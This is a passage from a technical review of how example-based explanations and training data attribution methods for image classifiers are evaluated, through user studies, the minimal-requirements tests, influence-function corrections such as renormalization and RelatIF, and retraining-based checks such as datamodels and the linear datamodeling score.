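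The result for dogs reverses if the photographs are weighted by how often each kind occurs in the original data. The network labels about 71% of the dog photographs correctly and with high confidence. People who saw neighbours accepted 97.5% of these, while the control group accepted 86.7%. After the reweighting, the neighbours group reached 82.9% accuracy, more than any other group and slightly more than a program that accepted every label above a certain confidence (81.1%). A display that makes people more trusting will raise their accuracy wherever the model is usually right, but it could be harmful in a job where people are meant to catch the rare mistakes.

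Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test with eleven machine-learning researchers. The six who saw neighbours averaged 76.7% and the five who saw GradCAM heatmaps averaged 68.0%, but with so few people, the size of the advantage is very uncertain.

### Opinions about the model

Some experiments with retrieved examples measure people's opinions of a model instead of their performance. *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface* (Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook, 2019) tested 1,150 users of QuickDraw, a website where people draw an object and a network tries to recognise it. When the network failed, some users saw training drawings of the object they had meant to draw (a normative explanation). Others saw similar drawings of other objects (a comparative explanation).

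Users who received normative explanations felt that they understood the system better and thought it more capable, even though it had just failed to recognise their drawing. Comparative explanations didn't always improve people's opinions, and the researchers suggest this may be because they sometimes exposed the network's limitations. If so, the examples that revealed more about the network did less to improve people's opinions of it. Both kinds of explanation followed a single failure, and participants had no task that would show whether a better opinion was deserved.

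*Play MNIST For Me!* (Ford, Kenny and Keane, 2020) comes closer to a right answer. In its two experiments, 349 people judged how correctly a network read handwritten digits. Some saw similar digits from the training data to explain each individual prediction, while others saw no explanation. Those who saw the examples judged the network's mistakes to be more correct, whereas a display meant to expose errors should make them seem less correct.

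*Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example* (Kenny, Ford and colleagues, 2021) reports three experiments that varied a network's error rate from 3% to 60%. Showing examples affected only how people perceived errors. Similar digits make a particular error look more excusable, but people who keep seeing errors still notice that the system is unreliable. Once the error rate rose above 4%, people trusted the network less and considered it less correct and less reasonable.

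### Examples that describe a whole model

Example images can also show what a network, or part of it, responds to in general. These images don't explain any single prediction, but the experiments on them use stricter tasks.

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) compared two ways to explain a feature map, a part of a network that responds to a particular pattern such as stripes. One is a popular method that generates an artificial image to excite the feature map as strongly as possible. The other shows ordinary photographs that also excite it strongly. Participants saw one kind of image and then chose which of two new photographs would produce the stronger response. Ten people took part in the main experiment, and 23 in a second one that confirmed its findings.

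Participants were right 82% of the time with artificial images and 92% with photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. Without any reference images they did little better than guessing, which shows that the images supplied the information. The photographs came from ImageNet's validation set, which the network doesn't learn from. The researchers also made the choice as easy as possible by picking test photographs that produced extremely strong or weak responses, so the 92% is closer to an upper limit than to a typical result.

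An experimenter has to know a model's biases to test whether examples help people find them. *Two4Two* (Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt, 2021) presents a program that draws two animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy. The animals are invented, so participants have no prior expectations about what they should look like. They differ in the position of their legs, and an experimenter can link other features to one of them, for example by making one animal blue more often.

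Schuessler and colleagues showed 30 people a grid of 150 images, arranged by how confidently the network assigned each to one animal or the other. Most (83%) noticed that the network used the legs, but only 43% found a colour bias and 47% a bias in how the animals were rotated. A better explanation could therefore still show an improvement over the grid.

In the follow-up, Sixt and colleagues first checked which features their new network relied on. They changed one feature of an image at a time and recorded how often the prediction flipped. Moving the legs flipped it in 41.7% of cases, changing the animal's colour in 7.1% and changing the shape of the blocks in 3.9%. Changing the background flipped 2.6% of predictions, but in no consistent direction, unlike changes to colour and shape. These measurements provided a ground truth for the questions participants answered.

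The researchers registered their hypotheses and statistical tests in advance, collected responses from 240 people and kept 192 after checking for misunderstandings. Each person judged whether five features were relevant to the network, using one of three displays. All of them contained 50 images:

- A grid of sample images sorted by the network's output, similar to the one in the earlier study.
- Counterfactuals, which are altered versions of an image that show what would push the network's output towards the other animal.
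- Concepts, which are patterns that a program finds inside the network and illustrates with rows of five example images, highlighting the regions that match.

People got 80.8% of answers right with the plain grid and 84.5% with counterfactuals, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. With concepts they got only about 32%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so an explanation can evidently mislead people. Many were confused because the highlights covered the whole animal and could have referred to its colour, shape or posture.

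With counterfactuals, 82% of people found the difficult colour bias, compared with 59% with the grid. But more people also said the network used the background, which had changed very slightly in the altered images. Nobody would have known this was a mistake without measurements of what the network used.

The participants' written comments show that many expected every image to fit a rule, and dismissed colour because they could see some blue animals of both kinds. Most people who reasoned this way missed the colour bias. A network's reliance on colour is a tendency with exceptions. People shown training examples may make the same mistake, for example by dismissing the sofa because one of three retrieved cats is on a carpet.

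### Usefulness and cause

Nguyen and colleagues included a heatmap made without the classifier, by a separate program that marks the most prominent object in a photograph. On ImageNet, people who saw this heatmap got 72.1% right, compared with 72.6% for people who saw GradCAM. On dogs, they did slightly better than the GradCAM group (61.7% against 60.6%). Accuracy on this task therefore couldn't show whether a heatmap was computed from the classifier.

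The same problem arises with retrieved photographs, even when they clearly help. In one of the ImageNet cases, the network labelled a bird called a bee-eater as a lorikeet, a kind of parrot. The three retrieved lorikeets had a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the test photograph lacked, so a participant could see that the label was wrong. The photographs helped by showing what lorikeets look like, which a bird guide could have done as well. ImageNet has about 1,300 training photographs per class, so deleting these three would probably not have changed the prediction, and participants would have done equally well whether or not it did.

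A better control group could narrow down where the benefit comes from. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, all participants saw three random training photographs of the predicted class before each question, which is close to a good random baseline for visual inspection. Neighbours gave a further advantage on ImageNet, so choosing similar photographs may well have mattered. To test whether the similarity had to come from this particular classifier, an experimenter could show another group neighbours chosen by an unrelated network or by comparing pixels. If that group did equally well, the benefit would not depend on how the classifier works. If it did worse, the classifier's representation would have contributed something, but only retraining could show whether the photographs had influenced the prediction.

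A display can also hide evidence that would expose an error. Nguyen and colleagues searched only the training photographs of the predicted class. When the network mistook one breed for another, the nearest photographs in the whole training set may have shown the correct breed, but the display excluded them. Participants instead saw the three photographs of the wrong breed that were most similar to the test photograph, and they accepted 67% of the wrong labels instead of 58%. A designer who judged displays by how readily people accept predictions would mistake this increase for an improvement.

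An explanation can be faithful and still do poorly in an experiment with people. ProtoTree computes its prediction by comparing the photograph with its prototypes, so the prototypes it shows are part of how it reaches an answer. Yet participants in HIVE couldn't use them to tell right predictions from wrong ones, and how they judged similarity had almost nothing in common with how the model computes it.

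## Tests of minimal requirements

Experiments with people are slow, and they can't show whether the retrieved photographs depend on the classifier at all. Hanawa and colleagues therefore devised three automatic tests, which they call minimal requirements, and applied them to fourteen ways of scoring training examples. They consider a method that fails any test unsuitable for similarity explanations, but a method that passes all three may still be bad.

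### The three tests

S(x, z) is the attribution score of training example z for test input x, z* is the training example with the highest score, and ŷ is the class the model predicts for x.

The model randomization test comes from research on heatmaps. The experimenter computes S(x, z) for every training example with the trained model, then does the same with a model of the same design whose parameters are random. Each set of scores puts the n training examples in an order. If d is the difference between an example's two ranks, Spearman's rank correlation (without ties) is:

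- ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

One test applies a method to a good classifier and to one that has learned nothing, then compares the two resulting rankings of the training examples using Spearman's rank correlation, ρ. This equals 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. The test requires a ρ close to 0, because a ranking that is the same for both classifiers can't reflect what the good one learned. A search by pixel distance fails with a ρ of exactly 1, since it doesn't use the classifier.

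The identical class test requires the top training example to carry the predicted label:

- label(z*) = ŷ

If the model mistakes a fox for a cat, the explanation must show a training example of a cat to pass the test. The result is the share of test inputs for which this condition holds.

For the identical subclass test, the experimenter merges the original classes into larger ones and trains the model on those. Suppose the model only has to tell animals from vehicles, and the test photograph shows a cat. A frog from the training data would satisfy the identical class test, since both are animals, but "this is an animal because that frog was an animal" is an odd explanation for a cat. The subclass test requires a cat:

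- subclass(z*) = subclass(x)

Hanawa and colleagues randomly assigned each original class to one of two new classes, A and B, so A might contain cats, ships and trucks. The test uses only inputs that the model classifies correctly, because the original class can't match when the predicted new class is wrong.

### Fourteen scores on six data sets

Hanawa and colleagues used two image datasets (MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR-10), two text datasets (TREC's questions and AGNews's news items) and two tables of measurements (Vehicle and Segment). They trained logistic regression and a neural network on each, plus a larger network on CIFAR-10, for a total of thirteen combinations of model and dataset. They repeated each test ten times. Each time, they trained a model on a random part of the data, such as 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, drew 500 test inputs and scored every training example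 for each test input.

The table shows eight of the fourteen scores, with success rates averaged over the combinations. "Raw inputs" means pixels, words or measurements, used without the model.

| Score | Model randomization | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of raw inputs | Failed | 66.9% | 62.1% |
| Last-layer distance | Passed | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| Last-layer cosine | Passed | 88.8% | 63.6% |
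| Cosine over all hidden layers | Failed | 87.1% | 73.8% |
| Influence function | Passed | 37.2% | 30.9% |
| Relative influence (RelatIF) | Passed | 77.9% | 65.9% |
| Gradient dot product | Passed | 70.1% | 40.3% |
| Gradient cosine | Passed | 99.6% | 75.3% |

Hanawa and colleagues recommend the gradient cosine, the only score that did well on every test. Its lead in the subclass test is less secure than it appears in the table, because the rows average over different sets of models. Logistic regression has no hidden layers, so the hidden-layer scores cover only the seven neural networks. On those seven, the gradient cosine averages about 72% and the cosine over all hidden layers about 74%.

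The cosine over all layers counts as a failure because, on some data, its rankings changed little when the parameters were random. The correlation between the rankings from trained and random parameters was 0.78 on MNIST, though only 0.09 or less on CIFAR-10. Last-layer cosine passed despite a correlation of 0.60 on Segment. The definition requires a "small" correlation but sets no limit, so putting the cutoff between 0.60 and 0.78 is a matter of judgement.

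Cosine similarity between raw inputs doesn't use the network at all, yet it found the right subclass almost as often as last-layer cosine similarity did. On MNIST it did better, finding the right subclass 95% of the time compared with 89%.

A stricter version of the class tests requires all ten of the highest-scoring examples to match, so it is better suited to explanations that show several photographs. On CIFAR-10 with the smaller network, gradient cosine still met the class requirement for 92% of test photographs, compared with 33% for last-layer cosine. Gradient cosine met the subclass requirement for only 1%.

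### How long gradients win

With the smaller CIFAR-10 network, the influence function retrieved an example of the predicted class 10% of the time, which is what random picks would achieve with ten classes. Hanawa and colleagues trace such failures to the lengths of the gradients. A dot product can be split into lengths and direction:

- g(x) · g(z) = ‖g(x)‖ ‖g(z)‖ cos(g(x), g(z))

The length of the test gradient is the same for every training example, so the ranking depends on the training gradient's length multiplied by its cosine with the test gradient. For example, if the test gradient has length 1, a training photograph of a cat with a gradient of length 1 and a cosine of 0.8 scores 0.8. A mislabelled truck has a gradient almost at right angles to the test gradient, with a cosine of 0.02, but the gradient's length is 100, so the truck scores 2. It would rank above the cat even if the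 cat's cosine were 1, the maximum.

In general, example B beats example A, whatever direction A's gradient has, if:

- ‖g(A)‖ < ‖g(B)‖ cos(g(x), g(B))

The same reasoning applies to the influence function, because g(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z) is the dot product of H^(−1/2)g(x) and H^(−1/2)g(z). On CIFAR-10, the influence function and the gradient dot product almost always picked from the very few training photographs that had extremely long vectors of this kind. The same few photographs came up for test images of different classes.

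Replacing the dot product with a cosine often fixes the problem. It raised the influence function's success in the class test from 29% to 99% for the network trained on TREC, and from 9% to 82% for the one trained on MNIST. For the smaller CIFAR-10 network, however, success rose only from 10% to 12%. The plain gradient cosine reached 99% on that network, so the inverse Hessian, or the way the researchers computed it, probably caused the remaining failures.

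### The low-loss penalty

Most examples with long gradients are ones that the model gets wrong. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is the product of how strongly the loss responds to the model's output and how strongly the output responds to the parameters. For a two-class classifier that gives an example's assigned label probability p, the first factor has size 1 − p. This is 0.01 for an ordinary cat with p = 0.99 and 0.9 for a mislabelled cat with p = 0.1. If their second factors are equally large, the mislabelled cat's gradient is 90 times as long.

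Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, call this the low-loss penalty. They prove that for models with a single output and common loss functions, a lower loss always means a smaller first factor.

The penalty makes some sense for single examples, because a model that already fits an example well gains little from another training step on it, but it can fail badly for groups. In one experiment, Hammoudeh and Lowd trained networks to tell frogs from airplanes using 10,000 photographs and 150 handwritten zeros labelled "airplane". A network trained without the zeros classified new zeros at close to chance, with an error rate of 47.5%. Networks trained with them called every new zero an airplane, so the 150 zeros clearly determined that answer.

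None of the four standard estimators tested, including influence functions and TracIn, consistently placed zeros among the five most influential examples for a new zero. Influence functions ranked frogs highest. Training on all the zeros together had taught the networks to recognize them so well that each one's loss was often several orders of magnitude smaller than a photograph's. Its gradient was correspondingly small, so the estimators gave each individual zero little influence.

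The remedy, renormalization, replaces every gradient g in a method's formula with g/‖g‖, which has length 1. Renormalized TracIn is the gradient cosine summed over the checkpoints of a training run. After renormalization, the top five were consistently zeros.

Hammoudeh and Lowd also tested the scores by removing high-scoring examples from ordinary CIFAR-10 data and retraining. They used five pairs of classes and chose test photographs that the networks sometimes misclassified. Removing the examples with the highest renormalized scores caused at least as many errors on those photographs as removing those with the highest original scores, whatever share of the data they removed. Dividing out the lengths can therefore help find groups of examples that matter, as well as make the display tidier.

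### Relative influence

Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) reach a similar correction from a different starting point in *RelatIF*. They noticed that influence functions tend to return outliers and mislabelled examples, which affect the whole model and hence nearly every prediction. They wanted examples that matter for one particular prediction, so they asked which training example, when reweighted, changes the test loss most if the parameters may move only a small fixed distance δ.

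The answer takes two steps. Write I for the influence score g(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z). Changing the weight of z by ε moves the parameters by ε‖H⁻¹g(z)‖, so the limit allows an ε of at most δ/‖H⁻¹g(z)‖. The test loss changes by ε|I|, which at that limit equals δ|I|/‖H⁻¹g(z)‖. Since δ is the same for every example, the ranking depends on:

- Relative influence: I / ‖H⁻¹g(z)‖

For a given test input, this method ranks each training example z by the cosine between the test gradient and the shift in parameters that z causes. A second version limits the expected squared change in the loss instead of the distance the parameters move, and it divides the influence I by the square root of z's influence on itself. Hanawa and colleagues tested this second version.

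One of Barshan and colleagues' models classifies surnames by language. For the Russian name Vasyukov, influence functions retrieved Russian names that the model misclassified as Japanese, such as Tokovoi and Nasikan. RelatIF retrieved Gasyukov, Tzarakov and others with the same ending. Most readers will prefer the second list, but someone looking for faults in the model might learn more from the first. Barshan and colleagues agree that the better choice depends on the user.

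For each of 100 test digits, they also removed the training example that each method ranked highest, retraining a logistic regression each time. The loss on the test digit changed by an average of 0.0106 with the influence function's choice, 0.0084 with RelatIF's and 0.0048 with the nearest neighbour. The standard errors are about 0.0025, so the influence function's advantage over RelatIF may not be real. But removing the influence function's choices affected the rest of the data about eleven times as much as removing RelatIF's.

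This result is consistent with Hammoudeh and Lowd's. An outlier can be the most influential single example even when a group of ordinary examples, each with a small gradient, has more influence in total.

### Checking whether the same examples recur

A researcher can look for globally influential examples without retraining anything. The procedure is to find the top training example for each of many test inputs and count how many different ones there are. Barshan and colleagues did this with 10,000 test inputs for each of two models:

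| | Different top examples, MNIST | Different top examples, CIFAR-10 | Average probability of the correct label, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 2,704 | 2,279 | 43% |
| RelatIF, limit on parameters | 8,582 | 8,264 | 92% |
| RelatIF, limit on loss | 8,776 | 8,336 | 93% |

The last column gives the probability that the model assigned to the retrieved examples' own labels. The influence function returned examples that the model fitted poorly, as expected from the low-loss penalty.

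A low count of different training examples suggests that the display reveals little about any one prediction. A high count is much weaker evidence that the display is informative, because drawing a random photograph for each test input from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs would yield about 9,060 different ones, more than either version of RelatIF. Repetition can also be correct, since a faithful method has to return the same mislabelled example 500 times if 500 test photographs depend on it.

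### Why the gradient cosine finds the right class

Logistic regression is simple enough to show where the success rate of 99.6% comes from. The model has a list of weights w_c for each class c and computes from them a probability p_c for every class. For an example with label y, the gradient of the loss with respect to w_c is the input multiplied by p_c − 1 if c = y, and by p_c otherwise. Collect these multipliers in a list r, called the residual. With x and z now standing for the two inputs themselves, Hanawa and colleagues derive:

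- g(x) · g(z) = (r(x) · r(z)) (x · z)
- Gradient cosine = cos(r(x), r(z)) × cos(x, z)

The residual includes the label, so its entry for the labelled class can't be positive and its other entries can't be negative. The residuals of two examples with the same label therefore have matching signs at every position. Their cosine can't be negative, but it can be if the examples have different labels.

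Suppose the model gives a test photograph probabilities of 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for ship. With the predicted label "cat", the residual is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). A training cat with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has the residual (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1), and the cosine between the two residuals is about 0.996. A training dog with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 has the residual (0.3, −0.4, 0.1), and its cosine with the test residual is about −0.84. Brightness values are never negative, so cos(x, z) is never negative either. This dog therefore can't outrank any of the cats, however much it resembles the test photograph.

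With only two classes, the residuals of any two examples point in exactly the same or exactly opposite directions. The gradient cosine then equals cos(x, z) for training examples with the predicted label and −cos(x, z) for all others. The weights therefore affect it only by determining the predicted label, and the method ranks the training photographs with that label by pixel similarity. The results of the subclass test, which uses two merged classes, fit this. For logistic regression on CIFAR-10, the cosine of raw pixels found the right subclass 31% of the time and the gradient cosine 39%.

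Deep networks are more complicated, but Hanawa and colleagues found that the residuals also largely separate same-class from different-class examples in the smaller CIFAR-10 network. Residuals alone did no better than chance at finding the subclass, so the information about subclass must come from the rest of the gradient. The comparison with last-layer cosine in the identical class test is uneven because gradient cosine uses the training labels directly, whereas last-layer cosine reflects them only through what the model learned.

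### Passing without explaining anything

A program that gives every training example a random score, and draws new scores for each model, passes the model randomization test. With 5,000 training examples, the rank correlations between its scores for different models would scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.014. The test detects rankings that stay the same when the model changes, but it doesn't show whether a ranking that changes reflects the model or is noise.

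The same program can pass the identical class test with a small change. For each training example, it draws a random number between 0 and 1 and adds 1 if the example has the predicted label. The top example then always has the predicted class, so the program scores 100%, slightly better than the gradient cosine. It also still passes the model randomization test. With ten equally common classes, the rank correlation is about 0.27 when the random model predicts the same class as the trained one, and about −0.03 when it doesn't. The average is zero if the two models agree a tenth of the time.

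The identical subclass test is harder to fool in this way. If each merged class combined five of the ten classes, the program would find the right subclass only 20% of the time. But searching by raw inputs does well on easy data such as MNIST, where it scored 95%.

Averaging the correlations over test inputs can also make a method seem more dependent on the model than it is. In two-class logistic regression, the gradient cosine gives identical scores for the trained and the random model when both predict the same label, and exactly reversed scores when they don't. If each happens half the time, the correlations of 1 and −1 average to zero, which suggests that the method depends heavily on the model, although it depends on the model only through the predicted label. Hanawa and colleagues ran the randomization test on data with at least four classes, so their results may not have this problem.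 Reporting the spread of the correlations as well as their average would reveal it.

The test could also reject a good method, because it relies on a random model's scores having nothing in common with useful ones. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) reports that scores from TRAK, a gradient-based method, were informative even when the networks had random parameters. The scores carried some information about how models retrained on different subsets would behave, and they helped to find labels that the researchers had flipped. One example's influence on another evidently comes partly from the data and the network's design, before any training. A faithful method may therefore rank examples somewhat similarly for the trained and random models, so a moderate correlation is weaker evidence against it than a correlation of 1.

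### Expectations built into a number

The two class tests avoid several weaknesses of visual inspection. Nobody chooses which examples to show, every method is tested on hundreds of inputs, and no rater can favour the new method. But the tests require what a viewer of the figure would already expect, which is that the training examples shown for a cat are also cats. A success rate of 99.6% measures how often the display meets that expectation, not whether the expectation is correct for the model.

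The identical class test can wrongly fail a method that measures influence. Koh and Liang found dogs among the training images that seemed most helpful for recognising a fish. If one such dog is among the ten highest-scoring examples, the method fails the stricter version of the test on that photograph, even if retraining confirms that the dog mattered. Researchers who do retrain require more than a matching class. In the removal test of *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), the "random" baseline removes training examples from the same class as the test input, so a method that only finds the right class would do no better than the baseline.

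The expectation can also be wrong for similarity. Last-layer cosine met the class requirement in 78% of cases with the smaller CIFAR-10 network, which was 72% accurate, and in practically all cases with the larger one, which was 89% accurate. When the smaller network's nearest neighbour for a "cat" is a dog, the network does represent the two as similar, so it is correct to show the dog. The lower score is probably due more to the network than to the method.

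The subclass test has the same difficulty. A network that only has to separate A from B could discard the difference between cats and ships in A, and a faithful similarity explanation would then mix them. Hanawa and colleagues recognised this and plotted the hidden representations to check whether their networks still separated the subclasses. They found fairly clear clusters for MNIST and TREC but only vague ones for CIFAR-10 and AGNews. The plots combined all hidden layers, so they don't show whether the last layer on its own preserves the difference.

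### The authors' defence

Hanawa and colleagues present the tests as necessary conditions that cover only limited aspects of a good explanation. They say that only the model randomization test concerns faithfulness and that the two class tests concern plausibility. On this reading, the fact that a worthless program can pass, or that the class tests reward what people expect, is not an objection to the tests.

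They justify the class tests by citing research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Users who see a dog offered as the reason for the answer "cat" may start to ignore the model even when it is right. They require the right subclass for a similar reason, since some users may not accept a frog as a reason for calling a cat an animal. They merged the classes at random so that no method could benefit from a particular grouping.

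This defence is sound for the stated purpose of choosing a similarity display that won't put users off. It doesn't support ranking the passing methods by faithfulness. The influence function's 37.2% also doesn't show how well it estimates influence, since the test never removes a training example.

The class tests also involved no users, so the link to trust is an assumption. Nguyen and colleagues did test people, using a display whose neighbours always came from the predicted class. That display would score 100% on the identical class test, yet it led people to accept more wrong labels for dog breeds.

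### An objection from research on feature explanations

*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, January 2026) criticises two common ways to evaluate explanations that rate the importance of input features. A Rashomon set is a group of models that make similar predictions, possibly for different reasons. The paper covers only tables of data, such as credit records, and doesn't discuss training examples.

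Rawal and colleagues tested two sensitivity metrics, which alter the features that an explanation marks as important and measure how much the model's output changes. The altered records may be unlike any real ones, and a model can behave differently on them. The test models relied on race or gender for real records but had been modified to behave misleadingly on artificial ones. The two metrics failed to prefer the correct explanation in 10 of 20 comparisons. The researchers' own metric, which uses only real records, made no mistakes in 10 comparisons.

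This criticism doesn't apply directly to the model randomization test, which changes the model's parameters and leaves the inputs alone. Rawal and colleagues demand that explanations depend on the model, which is what the test checks. A related worry does apply, because a random network differs from a trained one as much as an artificial record differs from a real one, which makes the two networks easy to tell apart. A method that passes may still be unable to distinguish two good classifiers, one that recognises cats and one that recognises sofas. Comparing the rankings for two such classifiers would be a more demanding test.

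They also criticise metrics that compare explanations with one fixed right answer per input, regardless of the model. This criticism applies well to the class tests. If the classifier that recognises cats and the one that recognises sofas both answer "cat", the requirement in the identical class test is the same for both, so a method that showed the same three cats for each would get full marks.

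### Later use

The class tests are still in use. Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues (2024), in *DualView*, applied both to their own attribution method and its competitors on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They describe the tests as measuring how good a method is as a similarity metric. They also give a baseline for the success rates, which is that random scores should succeed in 1/C of cases when there are C equally common classes. A success rate of 30% is therefore three times chance with ten classes, but hardly better than chance with four.

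Yolcu and colleagues also used a test that measures how quickly deliberately mislabelled training examples can be found using a method's scores. The quanda software includes a test of this too. In another test, they altered some training images of a single class in the same way. When a test image with the same alteration fooled the model, they checked whether the top example was one of the altered training images. A retrieved example with the predicted label can still be wrong in this test, because the class also contains unaltered images.

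## Checking scores against retrained models

A program can retrieve training examples of the right class every time, even if it contains no information about how those examples affected the model. To measure their effect, an experimenter can remove some of them, retrain the model, and compare the change in its output with the change that the attribution scores predict. Researchers call this test counterfactual because it compares the real model with one trained on different data.

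S is the whole training set, R is the set of removed examples, S∖R is the rest, and f(x; S) is the output of a model trained on S when given test photograph x. The output can be the loss on x, or a number that rises with the model's confidence in the correct label. The choice of R determines what a good result means and how many times the experimenter has to train a model.

### Leave-one-out retraining

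The classic test removes a single example, an approach that Bareeva and colleagues trace to the statisticians Cook and Weisberg in 1982. With the loss as the output, the effect of training example z is:

- Leave-one-out effect: f(x; S∖{z}) − f(x; S)

A positive value means the loss rises without z, so z helped. Measuring the effect of one example takes two training runs, and measuring it for all n examples takes n + 1, or 50,001 for CIFAR-10. The test photograph isn't used in training, so the same retrained models give the effects for every test photograph.

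Koh and Liang used this test in 2017 to check their influence function. They trained logistic regression on 55,000 handwritten digits and picked a test digit that the model misclassified. One at a time, they removed the 500 training digits with the largest scores, whether positive or negative. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. This was the easy case because logistic regression meets the conditions that the formula assumes.

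For a harder test, Koh and Liang trained a small neural network with 2,616 parameters on a tenth of the digits. Its training had not fully converged, and its loss was not bowl-shaped. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was still 0.86 for the 100 most influential digits. But after removing each digit, they continued training from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps rather than starting again. This keeps the new network close to the old one, which is the situation the formula describes, so the result may not apply to networks retrained from scratch.

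In the same test, the influence function greatly overestimated the effects of removing training examples from a support vector machine, another simple classifier. This model's loss has a sharp corner, where the second derivative doesn't exist. When Koh and Liang rounded off the corner slightly in computing the scores, the correlation rose to 0.95.

Removing only the examples with the largest scores can reveal examples that a method overrated, but not important ones that it missed. If a method gives an important photograph a score near zero, nobody will remove it and find out that it mattered. Also removing a random sample of low-scoring examples would let the test detect such misses.

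### Removing groups

Removing one photograph out of 50,000 rarely changes much, and random variation between training runs can easily hide so small a change. Groups have larger effects, and people often want to know about groups anyway, such as all the patients from one hospital. The effect of removing group R is f(x; S∖R) − f(x; S), and measuring it takes one run per group plus one for the original model. To predict the effect, most methods add up the scores of the group's members. For the influence function, this gives:

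- Predicted rise in loss: (1/n) Σ score(z), summed over all z in R

The sum relies on additivity, the assumption that an example has the same effect whichever others disappear with it.

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tried to make the prediction fail. They trained logistic regression on five data sets and built 1,700 groups for each, containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples, which meant retraining about 8,500 models. The effect of removing a random group should be easy to predict, because the remaining data still resemble the original. So the researchers also built groups of similar examples, and groups whose members all had large positive or all had large negative scores.

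The predicted amounts were often far off, usually too small, but they put the groups in nearly the right order, with Spearman correlations between 0.89 and 0.99.

The underestimates occur because the Hessian in the influence function still includes the curvature that the removed examples contributed. In a model with one parameter, if the group supplies a share s of the total curvature, a more accurate approximation multiplies the predicted shift by 1/(1 − s). Removing a group that supplies half the curvature then moves the parameter about twice as far as predicted. The groups keep their predicted order if their shares are similar, but the order can change if the shares differ widely. Koh and colleagues show that the strong correlation does not always hold, and they didn't test deep networks.

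### Datamodels

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, turned the problem around. Instead of computing scores from one model and checking them by retraining, they retrained first and derived the scores from the results. For each test photograph x, they fitted a linear formula that predicts the output from a list of which training examples were present:

- f(x; S′) ≈ b + Σ wᵢ, summed over all examples i in S′

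Here S′ is a subset of the training set, b is a constant and wᵢ is the weight of example i, which serves as its attribution score. The output is the margin, the model's raw score for the correct class minus its highest raw score for a wrong one. A negative margin means the model misclassifies the photograph. The fitting procedure penalises large weights, so most of the 50,000 weights are zero.

The researchers trained 300,000 networks for CIFAR-10, each on a different random half of the photographs. Training one network took 17 seconds on a fast graphics processor. A machine with eight of these processors could train about 40,000 networks a day, so training all of them would have taken a little over a week.

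To test the formulas, Ilyas and colleagues drew new random halves of the training set, trained 100 networks on each and averaged the outputs. The correlation between predicted and actual margins was above 0.99. This figure pools many test photographs, so formulas that captured only how easy or hard each photograph is would also do well on it. But the researchers report that a strong relationship remains for individual photographs.

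They also removed sets chosen to have a large effect, which resemble an explanation more than random halves do. For each test photograph, they chose sets in five ways, including by other methods' rankings, and in six sizes from 10 to 1,280 examples. Predicted and actual effects had a Spearman correlation of 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on a collection of satellite images. Removing a larger set usually has a larger effect, so pooling the sizes probably raises these figures too. Even so, the figures are strong evidence that adding up weights can work for deep networks when the weights come from enough retraining.

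### The linear datamodeling score

Few researchers can train 300,000 networks for every model they want to explain. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, proposed a test that needs only a few hundred and works for any method that gives each training example a score. Their linear datamodeling score, or LDS, takes four steps:

1. Draw m random subsets S₁, …, Sₘ of the training set, all of the same size, such as half the data.
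2. Train a model on each subset and record its output for x. The output here must rise with confidence in the correct label.
3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the examples in it. Call the sum g(Sⱼ).
4. Compute the Spearman correlation ρ between the outputs and the sums.

- LDS for x = ρ( [f(x; S₁), …, f(x; Sₘ)], [g(S₁), …, g(Sₘ)] )

The result for a method is the average over many test examples. Random scores give an average near 0, and a method that puts all subsets in the right order gets 1.

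A tiny case shows the arithmetic. Four training examples have scores of 3, 1, 0 and −2, and the experimenter retrains on four of the possible pairs:

| Subset | Sum of scores | Rank | Retrained output | Rank | Difference d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 3 + 1 = 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| {1, 3} | 3 + 0 = 3 | 2 | 0.7 | 2 | 0 |
| {2, 4} | 1 − 2 = −1 | 3 | 0.2 | 4 | −1 |
| {3, 4} | 0 − 2 = −2 | 4 | 0.3 | 3 | 1 |

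The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 6 × 2 / (4 × (16 − 1)) = 0.8. The method correctly predicts that the subsets containing example 1 do best, but it puts the other two in the wrong order.

Multiplying all four scores by ten would leave the LDS at 0.8, because the LDS depends only on the order of the sums. Adding 2 to every score would also leave it unchanged, since each subset has two members and every sum would rise by 4. The scores would then be 5, 3, 2 and 0, and example 4 would no longer look harmful. A high LDS therefore doesn't confirm that an example with a positive score helped.

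Park and colleagues trained five models on each of 100 random halves of the training set to average out some of the random variation. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) derives corrections for the variation that remains. Researchers can reuse the same 500 models to evaluate any number of methods on any number of test examples, so LDS takes far less computation than removing a different set of examples and retraining for each prediction.

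### TRAK and its rivals

The method that Park and colleagues introduced along with LDS, TRAK, treats a deep network as if it were logistic regression. Close to its final parameters, the network's output changes almost linearly with them, so each example's gradient can take the place of its pixels as the input to a simpler model. TRAK compresses these gradients with a random projection, which shortens a list of millions of numbers to a few thousand while roughly preserving dot products. It then applies a known approximation to the leave-one-out effect in logistic regression:

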